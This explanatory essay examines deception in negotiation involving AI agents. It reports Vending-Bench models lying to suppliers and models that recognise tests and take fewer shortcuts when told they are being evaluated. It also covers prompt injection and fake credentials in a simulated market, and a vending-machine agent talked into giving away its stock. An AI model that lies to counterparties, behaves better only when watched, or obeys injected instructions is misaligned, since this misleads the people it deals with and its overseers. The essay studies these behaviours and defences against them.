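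Andon Labs averages each model's score over only five or six simulated years, and scores vary considerably between them. It reports Opus 5's score as $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, so the model's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that it performs better. The small number of runs also weakens claims that a model is honest. A model that lied in one simulated year out of five, on average, would still have about a one-in-three chance of telling no lies in five years (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A few quoted emails also cannot show how common lies are in runs of several thousand messages.

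### Models that suspect a test

A more serious difficulty is that a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. Claude Fable 5.2, which Andon Labs tested in November 2026, recalled the original Vending-Bench paper and some details of how the simulation calculates sales. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, missed bulk discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs thinks caution only partly explains the low score.

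A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation could make the evidence misleading in either direction. The model may lie more readily to suppliers it considers fictional than to real people, because nobody gets hurt, or it may behave better because it expects someone to read its emails. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the July arena knew they were in a simulation and broke their word.

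There is some evidence for the second possibility from a task that did not involve negotiation. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the researcher added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the figure only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, but it shows how a model could look more honest in a test than it is elsewhere.

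Anthropic's own checks also found signs of this kind of awareness. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that an AI judge concluded, in 43% of the test conversations examined, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had internally recognised a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the recognition made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an honest run of Vending-Bench is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

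### Promises to real customers

One way to reduce the suspicion is to let agents deal with real people. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise and run businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, published on 5 December 2026. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 businesses lost money.

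Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. The promises may have been optimistic rather than false, since a business can sell something before making it and the rules allowed 24 hours for delivery. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date and made 11 of the 12 sales, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business.

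GPT-6.2 Astra went to the opposite extreme from Neon, applying the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one it could have served in time. It sold nothing but still came first, with an average loss of $89, because it had spent so little. Neon came last, with an average loss of $256 and a single sale, so its readiness to make promises earned it almost nothing. But the test lasted just over three days, and the customers were buying at set prices. None of them had to decide, as a supplier does, whether to give up money now in return for an order later.

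## AI agents as the ones deceived

Companies also trust AI agents with money. A purchasing agent controls a budget, and a customer-service agent may be able to approve refunds. If a supplier lets an AI agent grant discounts, a buyer can make his false promise to the agent instead of to the supplier.

Cialdini's principles may help a negotiator deceive an AI agent, because language models learn from human writing. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, found in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026) that all seven principles made models more compliant. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted better than an older model.

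Developers train language models to be helpful and agreeable, so an agent may accept offers its owner would turn down. In the threshold model, this has the same effect as a refusal cost (r), even though the agent presumably feels no embarrassment about saying no.

### Asking an agent for money

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, tested how readily agents give away money. They ran a tournament among 15 agents, including leading commercial models, smaller open ones and two models they had trained themselves. In each game, one agent, the holder, learned that it had won $100 in a lottery. Its instructions told it to prioritize keeping the money but allowed it to donate or invest if that seemed reasonable. The other agent, the requester, tried to raise money for a cause. Each could send up to ten messages, and a separate AI judge recorded any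 sum the holder explicitly agreed to give.

Every agent played every other agent in both roles, for a total of 1,049 games. If a holder gives away $60 in a single game, the requester may have been persuasive or the holder may have been generous. Generosity is the more likely explanation if the holder also gives large sums to requesters that get nothing from anyone else.

Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variance in the share given away, and which agent requested it explained 2%. Most of the rest was variation between games played by the same two agents. Variance is based on squared differences, so these percentages make the gap look larger than it is in dollars. They imply that holders typically differed from one another about five times as much as requesters did.

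A few extreme agents accounted for part of the gap. Three holders, Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, gave away less than 2% of their money on average, while the two models the researchers had trained gave away 84% and 43%. When the researchers excluded all five as holders, and their own two models also as requesters, the figures were 22% and 4%, and holders differed a little more than twice as much as requesters.

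Requesters might have mattered so little because they all wrote similar messages. To test this, the researchers told them to plead for one identifiable person in half of the games and for a group in a crisis in the other half. The messages did change, with 80% naming an individual in the first version and 44% in the second. But requesters collected 19.8% of the money in the first version and 22.0% in the second. A statistical test ruled out a true difference of more than about $6.50 a game.

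The requesters also labelled their own tactics. Gratitude and rapport, which are close to Cialdini's liking principle, made up 35.5% of the labels, compared with 3.9% for urgency and 0.7% for reciprocity. Expressions of gratitude and urgency were associated with larger gifts even after the researchers controlled for which agents were playing. The gifts probably prompted some of the gratitude, since a requester that has just received money has a reason to express thanks.

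The tournament's rules forbade threats and deception. Requesters could invent the people they were pleading for, but a requester that followed the rules could not falsely promise to repay the money. The tournament therefore measured resistance to appeals rather than to false assurances. Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that requesters might matter more if they could supply evidence or make enforceable commitments. Forged evidence might also help them.

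### Refusing the first request

Most games ended near one extreme. The holder gave nothing in 47% of them and everything in 11%, and only 3% ended with a loss of more than half but not all of the money. The size of the first gift was a good predictor of whether the holder would lose everything. This happened in 4% of games when the first gift was $5 or less, 80% when it was $25 to $50, and 95% when it was larger.

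Freedman and Fraser's experiments with small first requests would suggest that a token gift commits an agent to giving more, but small first gifts did not often lead to large losses. However, the researchers did not assign the size of the first gift, so it may simply reflect how generous the agent was from the start.

All the holders had the same instructions, but individual holders refused anywhere from 27% to 100% of first requests. Those that refused more often lost less overall (rank correlation −0.73, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Part of this correlation is automatic, because money given in the first reply counts towards the total loss. But it was just as strong when the researchers measured refusals in half of each holder's games and losses in the other half. First replies from 20 games per agent predicted losses in the remaining games almost as well, so a company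 could test an agent in a small number of games before giving it a budget.

A holder could also limit its losses by giving small amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of first requests, but its first gifts averaged about $4.50 and it lost 10.8% of its money overall.

Across the 15 agents, success at requesting money had almost no correlation (0.14) with success at keeping it. Claude Opus 4.6, which had lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench, was one of the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder.

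Holders also wrote private notes before each reply. When a holder identified a persuasion attempt in its notes, the odds that it gave money in that reply were about a third lower. The notes may partly record a decision the model had already made, so this doesn't prove that spotting a tactic helps an agent resist it.

### Training agents to give or to refuse

Sadab and colleagues then tried to change how holders behaved. They further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant was always trying to persuade someone, with almost no examples of turning down a request. As a holder, the original model gave away 12% of its money, and the retrained one gave away 84%. The average gift in the first reply rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

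A company that trains a sales agent on persuasive conversations could do the same damage without noticing, because ordinary safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a request for a donation is not harmful. But the researchers had before-and-after results for only one model and did not train a comparison model on conversations that included refusals, so something other than the missing refusals may have caused the change.

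They also trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to refuse, using 842 replies by Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4 from games in which the requester got nothing. Its losses fell from 95% of its money to 1%. A second copy of Qwen3-4B learned to ask for money by imitating successful requesters. The table shows the share of the $100 that changed hands when the original and retrained versions played each other.

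| Requester | Original holder | Holder trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained to ask | 99.0% | 2.1% |

The table understates the value of skilled asking because the original holder gave away so much that a better requester had little left to gain. Against two other small models, the same training raised a requester's takings from 44% to 68%. A holder trained to refuse might also do worse against requesters more varied than these two versions of the same model.

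Refusing everything is the best strategy in this game because the holder gets nothing in return for a gift. A supplier's agent has a harder job because some promises are worth accepting. With the supplier's earlier figures, refusing every buyer is the better policy if 45% of them are sincere, but it costs her an average of $1,000 a deal if 70% are. The researchers did not test whether their trained holder could tell a good offer from a bad one.

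### Fake credentials in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) exposed AI agents to lies in a simulated market. The agents bought meals or building work from other agents representing restaurants and contractors. Each buying agent had to find a business that offered everything its customer wanted, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price.

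The researchers then added false claims to some businesses' descriptions. In one version, they listed awards and certificates the business did not have, a false claim of authority. In another, they invented happy customers, a form of social proof. In a third, they warned of contamination at nearby competitors, a lie that works like the buyer's claim that the supplier's other customer has gone.

Two other versions used prompt injection, which hides instructions to an AI model in text that the model is supposed to treat only as information. Prompt injection resembles business email compromise, but the target is an AI agent instead of an employee.

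Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but the more aggressive prompt injection had some effect. Fake credentials and social proof won extra payments from two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Prompt injection diverted every payment by those two models and GPT-4o to the dishonest business, according to the summary on Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page. The paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a caption on the web page rates it as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

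Even models that ignored fake credentials usually accepted the first proposal they received. They chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. A deceiver would have little need to rush such an agent with a fake deadline, because the agent already decides before comparing or checking anything.

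Agents also got worse results for their customers when Bansal and colleagues gave them more alternatives by raising the number of search results from 3 to 100. The benefit that Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, delivered to its customers fell by about two-thirds. A supplier's agent might similarly have many other customers to turn to and still use these alternatives poorly.

Developers have since released much stronger models, which may resist written lies better, but pictures could be harder to resist. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu et al., 2026) describes tests at Salesforce, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. In 450 scenarios, a selling agent tried to talk a buying agent into switching from its first choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. Product photos and images of social media posts made sales pitches about 17% more effective than text alone.

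The researchers also tested misleading images. Describing such an image in words made models more cautious, but showing it made them easier to persuade, and the more capable models were more vulnerable. A forged certificate might therefore convince an agent that would have doubted a written claim of certification, though the Salesforce article does not report testing forged documents.

### Giving away the stock

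People have also persuaded an AI agent to hand over real goods. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal agreed to let Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude, run a vending machine for its staff. Claudius ordered the stock and set the prices, according to the newspaper's account, republished by the Greek news site To Vima.

One journalist made up a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat and accused Claudius of violating it. He demanded that Claudius stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero, according to an extract in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). Another extract, in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, adds that Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that people had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". The original headline, preserved in the AI Incident Database, put the loss at hundreds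 of dollars.

The invented rule is a false claim of authority. It is also a weak one, because a rule about revealing identities does not justify giving away snacks. Claudius apparently did not question the rule or ask a manager to confirm it.

The episode doesn't show how easily a fraudster could have done the same. The journalists knew they were testing the machine, had weeks to try different stories and risked nothing if one failed. But a dishonest buyer could also try repeatedly to deceive a supplier's agent with little to lose, and would need to succeed only once. The stakes may grow, since Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the original office experiment had led to AI-run shops and cafes within a year.

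Agents in Vending-Bench have also trusted the wrong suppliers. Andon Labs attributed GPT-5.1's weak results mainly to too much trust. In one case, the model paid a supplier before settling the details of the order, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. Distrust can also be expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 placed small orders out of wariness and missed bulk discounts.

### Warm agents and strong agents

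A friendly manner affects the outcome even when both negotiators are machines. Researchers at MIT organised a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents took part in more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. An earlier version of the paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), covers about 120,000 of them. Warm agents reached more deals but gained less from each one, while dominant agents took a larger share.

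People showed a similar pattern. Nadler's law students reached agreement more often after a friendly call, while warm buyers paid more for the sugar bowl. The competition did not test whether a warm agent's false promises are more believable. Because entrants wrote their agents' instructions themselves, warm agents may also have differed from the others in ways besides warmth. MIT Sloan reports that one entrant's agent tricked its opponents into revealing private information, so at least some of the agents could be deceived.

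Some agents concede too much even when no one deceives them. In another Salesforce test, AI agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty and delivery date. When the researchers told selling agents what the buyer cared about most, the sellers did worse, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 22%. Venkit and colleagues found that the agents understood the other side's priorities but did not use them to win concessions. Sellers gave buyers the model, colour and interior they wanted and got little in return on price.

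More capable models seem to bargain better. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Greater capability increased both the total gains from a deal and the amount that stronger agents took from weaker ones. The requester hardly mattered in the tournament, perhaps because requesters there could only ask for a gift, while agents dividing the gains from a deal can also make offers and withhold agreement. The weaker agent's responses may also explain much of its loss.

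Yale University has announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models that examines which one performs best. The announcement did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

People may not notice that their AI agent has done badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in December 2025, AI agents with $100 each bought and sold the belongings of the company's staff. In the version that counted, 69 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger model got better prices, but people with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage.

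Better instructions may not make up for a weak model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of staff, and the researchers reran the market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells the stronger models, but the finding is consistent with the tournament, where holders with identical instructions gave away between 0% and 84% of their money.

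Reading an agent's messages may not reveal the problem either. Venkit and colleagues report that language models trying to persuade one another in simulated social networks acknowledged a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages, even though their choices had shifted. A supplier could therefore read everything her agent wrote to the buyer without finding where it began to believe in the spring orders.

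## Checking, contracts and rules that protect the target

A supplier who doubts the promise of spring orders may try to judge from the buyer's words and manner whether he is lying, but people are bad at this. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis covering 24,483 people without special training or equipment, found they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

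Suppose the supplier judges no better than these people and starts with a 0.45 chance that the buyer is sincere. If he strikes her as truthful, Bayes' rule puts the chance at

0.45 × 0.61 / (0.45 × 0.61 + 0.55 × 0.53) = 0.48.

If he strikes her as a liar, it falls to 0.40. Her threshold in the model is 0.60, so she should refuse whatever her impression of him.

Meeting a buyer face to face may not help a supplier tell whether he is lying. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, people who watched a video of a speaker were no more accurate than people who only heard the speaker or read a transcript. In one experiment in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, people caught 36% of lies on average. They paid too little attention to how surprising a statement was, and their suspicions depended too much on whether they had been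 lying themselves. A supplier could therefore ask how often similar-sized buyers order 5,000 units, and worry less about whether the buyer looks her in the eye.

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, an algorithm classified 67% of statements correctly, compared with 46% for unaided people. If it worked equally well on truths, lies and business promises, a favourable verdict would raise the supplier's estimate to 0.62, just enough for her to accept. But following its verdicts would earn her only a little over $100 more per deal than always selling to her other customer, while a check that revealed the buyer's plans with certainty would be worth $1,800.

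### Asking about problems

Direct questions can draw out facts a negotiator would otherwise hide, such as a faulty hard drive, but they may also provoke outright lies. Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, drew these conclusions from two studies, one with 80 people and one with 74 pairs. A target who is told a lie may still be better off than one who is told nothing, because she can check a specific false statement and has a stronger legal claim if she relies on it.

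The wording of the question also matters. In *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (2018), Minson, VanEpps and colleagues asked 219 people to sell a used iPod by online chat for a 5% share of the price. The iPod had twice frozen and lost all its music. The buyer, actually a computer script, asked one of three questions: "What can you tell me about it?", "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" or "What problems does it have?"

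In a second study, 101 people played hiring managers at a firm whose junior staff often complained of abuse. They met a job candidate face to face and believed they would earn an extra dollar if the candidate accepted. In a third study, researchers asked 900 people online about their own conduct at work, such as gossiping about a colleague. The table shows how many admitted the problem.

| Situation | General question | Question assuming no problem | Question assuming a problem |
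|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a faulty iPod | 8% | 61% | 89% |
| Recruiting for a firm with staff complaints | 12% | 39% | 100% |
| Describing one's own conduct at work | 0% | 19% | 28% |

The last row does not measure honesty directly, because some of those people presumably had nothing to admit. In the iPod study, 93% of sellers who were asked the general question mentioned at least one good feature, such as the protective case. Sellers who were asked the question that assumed a problem thought the buyer knew more and was more determined to get an answer, which partly explained why they were more honest.

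Such questions can seem rude. The hiring managers did not think less of candidates who asked them, but in a fourth study people judged a questioner more harshly for assuming an uncommon kind of misconduct.

A false promise is harder to expose in this way than a faulty iPod. If the supplier asks what might stop the orders, a deceiver can name believable risks and seem more honest for admitting them. The supplier will learn more by asking about facts behind the promise, such as which customers have agreed to take the 5,000 units and how many units the company bought last spring. She can then call those customers. The Program on Negotiation's *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation* similarly recommends, based on Schweitzer and Croson's work, preparing specific questions in advance, verifying the answers with outsiders and getting warranties in writing.

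Other ways of encouraging honesty have less support. The Program on Negotiation's *Deceptive Tactics in Negotiation* lists ten, including mentioning shared acquaintances and reminding the other side of the legal risks. When Denise Fleck and colleagues studied them in the laboratory, negotiators used them too late to deter deception and sometimes combined them with unethical tactics of their own.

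### Training people to recognise false authority

Training can help people resist at least one of the five principles. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught people to tell legitimate from illegitimate uses of authority in advertisements. Afterwards, people found the illegitimate advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more so, which means the training did not simply make them distrust all advertisements. The benefit lasted, extended to advertisements they had not studied and appeared outside the laboratory.

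In the last of the three studies, the training worked best when the researchers also showed participants that they, too, could be fooled. People who think only others fall for such tricks have little reason to use what they have learned.

These participants were judging advertisements, and nobody was pressing them to sign a contract. The training also addresses only one kind of lie. It might help a supplier question a fake title or an irrelevant expert, but it would not expose a real purchasing director who has no intention of ordering.

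### Why a penalty works better than judging character

The supplier can also change the deal so that less depends on whether the buyer is honest. Suppose he agrees to pay her $3,000 if the spring orders don't arrive. A broken promise then costs her $1,000 instead of $4,000, and her threshold becomes

p* = (1,000 + 2,000) / (6,000 + 1,000) = 0.43.

She can now accept at her original estimate of 0.45, although she has learned nothing about him. The deal is worth 0.45 × 6,000 − 0.55 × 1,000 = $2,150 to her, slightly more than her other customer would pay. A deceiver's gain falls from $4,000 to $1,000.

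| Penalty paid to the supplier | Her result if the promise is broken | Her threshold | Deceiver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$4,000 | 0.60 | $4,000 |
| $3,000 | −$1,000 | 0.43 | $1,000 |
| $4,000 | $0 | 0.33 | $0 |
| $6,000 | $2,000 | 0 | −$2,000 |

If the buyer has to pay the seller a $6,000 penalty for breaking the promise, she ends up as well off as if she had sold to her other customer, so she does not need to trust the buyer.

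The penalty also costs an honest buyer less on average than it costs a liar. An honest buyer who sees a 10% chance of losing his own customers expects to pay $300 on average, while a liar knows he will owe the full $3,000. Some liars may therefore walk away when the supplier proposes the clause. If half of them do and every sincere buyer stays, the chance that a remaining buyer is sincere rises from 0.45 to 0.62.

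All this assumes that she can collect the money. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, describe a computer manufacturer who plans to close her business but keeps selling machines with a warranty she knows she won't be able to honour. A penalty clause from such a company would be worth no more than the warranty. If c is the chance that the supplier can collect, she should accept only if

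0.45 × 6,000 − 0.55 × (4,000 − 3,000c) > 2,000,

which means that c must be above 0.91. Even a modest doubt about the buyer's finances is therefore enough to make the $3,000 penalty inadequate. Legal costs have a similar effect. If she has to spend $2,000 on a lawyer to recover the $3,000, her threshold is 0.56.

The supplier must also be able to prove that the buyer broke his promise. This is easier if he promised to order 5,000 units at a stated price by 30 April than if he promised her "most of our business", because she can't see what he buys from others. American courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum for breaking the promise if it punishes the buyer instead of reasonably estimating the supplier's loss.

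A deposit means the supplier doesn't have to collect the money later, because the buyer pays it before he gets the discount. But if the supplier holds the deposit, he has to trust her to give it back. They can avoid this by having a neutral third party hold it, provided the contract states clearly when each side is entitled to it.

The supplier could also charge the full price now and give the discount as a rebate once the orders arrive. A lying buyer would then gain nothing, and the supplier's threshold would fall to 0.33, or lower if she could still sell to her other customer. The buyer would have to trust her to pay the rebate, unless they agreed in advance that he could deduct it from his last invoice.

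Cramton and Dees argue that even completely selfish negotiators would pay for such protection, because without it honest people lose deals too. An honest buyer may therefore be glad to offer a deposit.

### AI advisers and detectors

Negotiators often leave such terms out of their agreements, but an AI system can suggest them. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a neutral AI intermediary that both sides could confide in. An information fiduciary is someone who receives private information and must not use it against the person who gave it.

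The 344 participants negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. Some pairs kept the deal they made. After the other pairs reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both sides accepted it. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Participants with the AI intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those without it.

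The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added terms on timing and payment in 70, assurances about the domain in 33 and written documentation in 21. Few pairs had included any such terms. Clear dates and documents could help a target prove that the other side broke a promise, but the study did not test protection against deception. The researchers told participants that they were not competing for their bonuses, and the attention they received in the interview may explain some of the added satisfaction.

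The timing is also a problem for a target such as the supplier, who would need the intermediary's help before she signed. Yang and Nyarko reason that people can safely reveal more once they have settled the price, because the other side can no longer use the information to change it. That is true of an honest buyer with an urgent need, but a buyer who has just won a discount with a false promise still has a reason to lie to the intermediary, and he can reject any penalty it proposes.

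Another kind of system warns people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI model that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For some participants, a tool labelled manipulative tactics in the model's messages, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, and explained what hidden aim they might serve. People who saw these warnings shifted their beliefs 78% less in the direction the model was pushing than people who did not.

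Everyone in this experiment was talking to a manipulative model, so the result does not show whether the tool can tell manipulation from honest advice. A constant warning to distrust the model might have worked just as well. In a negotiation, such a tool might flag a real deadline as often as an invented one. The main result was also about beliefs rather than actions, and a supplier might stay doubtful and still give the discount.

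Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, looked for deception in what each side stood to gain. Their detector reads messages from Diplomacy, the board game in which CICERO competed. It first works out which moves the sender is requesting and which he is promising. It then uses CICERO's estimates of each player's prospects to calculate three quantities:

- Bait: how much the target would gain by agreeing if the sender kept his promise.
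- Switch: how much worse off a target who agreed would be if he broke it instead.
- Edge: how much a sender who planned to break his promise would gain from the target's agreement.

In the supplier's case, the bait is $4,000, the difference between the $6,000 she would gain from the deal and the $2,000 she could get elsewhere. The switch is $10,000, because she would lose $4,000 instead of gaining $6,000. The edge is the $4,000 discount. A $3,000 penalty would cut the switch to $7,000 and the edge to $1,000.

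The researchers trained a classifier on these quantities and the text of the messages. They tested it on 1,000 messages, including 80 that the players who wrote them had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no specific proposal that it could analyse. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 45.5% of the messages when asked to judge them directly. Fewer than 10% of those were lies, barely better than choosing at random.

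A warning from the detector is therefore strong evidence of a lie, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence of honesty, since about 6% of unflagged messages were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. In a second set of games, which included games with CICERO, reviewers confirmed 73% of the detector's warnings. They compared the sender's promises with his later moves, so they could have mistaken a sincere change of plan for a lie.

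The approach also depends on good estimates of what each player stands to gain. CICERO could learn these from Diplomacy's fixed rules and known positions. A supplier may have only a rough idea of what a buyer would gain by cheating her, although she knows the size of the discount.

People also have to decide how much control to give an AI helper. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares an adviser that recommends a move, a coach that comments on the user's own plan, and a delegate that acts without the user's approval. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of more than 200 people who preferred an adviser but got better results from a delegate. A delegate would spare a supplier the embarrassment of saying no, but she couldn't overrule it if it relied on a false promise.

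### When a false promise is fraud

If these precautions fail, the supplier may be able to sue. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to expand the business when they meant to pay off pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as "the state of his digestion", so misstating an intention is misstating a fact.

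The lender in that case had also wrongly assumed that the company's property secured his loan. The court still let him recover his money, because the directors' lie had influenced him even if it was not his only reason for lending. A supplier who gave a discount partly because she liked the buyer could make the same argument.

The American doctrine of promissory fraud follows the same principle. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a statement of intention is fraudulent if the speaker does not have that intention, but a broken promise alone is not sufficient proof. The supplier would need other evidence that the buyer never meant to order, such as an internal email or proof that he had promised the same orders to three suppliers.

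AI agents may leave more evidence of intent than people do. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out its false price list step by step in its written reasoning. A supplier could use this record only if the buyer's company kept it and had to hand it over, and a court would still have to decide whether the agent's plan counted as the company's intention.

Courts are more tolerant when a buyer bluffs about the most he can pay, but other bluffs can lead to a lawsuit. A Massachusetts landlord, for example, was sued after being accused of inventing a rival tenant. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Negotiating With Liars* reports that Richard Shell objected in 1991 to a relaxed attitude towards lying in negotiations.

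A supplier can also lose a good claim by signing the wrong contract. Many contracts say that the document is the whole agreement, which can stop her from enforcing a spoken promise. If she also signs a statement that she did not rely on anything the buyer said, some courts will reject a fraud claim too. So she should insist that the contract include the promise of spring orders.

A company may have to pay for a false assurance even when nobody meant to deceive. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

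Air Canada suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the company had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also held that the customer had no duty to check one part of the website against another.

The customer won on grounds of negligent misrepresentation, which does not require proof of intent to deceive. This would help someone misled by an AI agent, whose intentions are hard to establish. But the tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot had misstated an existing policy, and a court might treat a promise about future orders differently. It might also expect a business to check more carefully than a bereaved traveller.

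### Rules on manipulation by AI

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a choice the person would not otherwise have made. It can apply even if the company behind the system did not intend the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

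A false promise by a buyer's AI agent might meet some of these conditions. But a regulator would have to decide whether a $4,000 discount is significant harm to the supplier, and whether the ban protects a company as well as the person who negotiates for it. The ban would be even harder to apply if the agent had deceived only another AI agent. The supplier would probably find it easier to sue for breach of contract.

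AI companies' safety policies mostly address larger dangers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, listed persuasion as one of four kinds of risk the company tracked as its models improved. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

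Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework addresses severe, large-scale harm, so a model could cheat many individual suppliers without reaching the threshold.

The difference between the companies is smaller than these documents suggest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The code too focuses on large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. Companies revise their policies often, so the 2025 versions may no longer describe what they do.

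In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to these frameworks, had no separate threshold for persuasion. The company addressed deception mainly through its rules for users, which prohibit fraud, and its instructions for the model's character. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 comes closest to covering an ordinary business deal, because it says the model should almost never lie to anyone it interacts with. Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, nevertheless lied in Vending-Bench.
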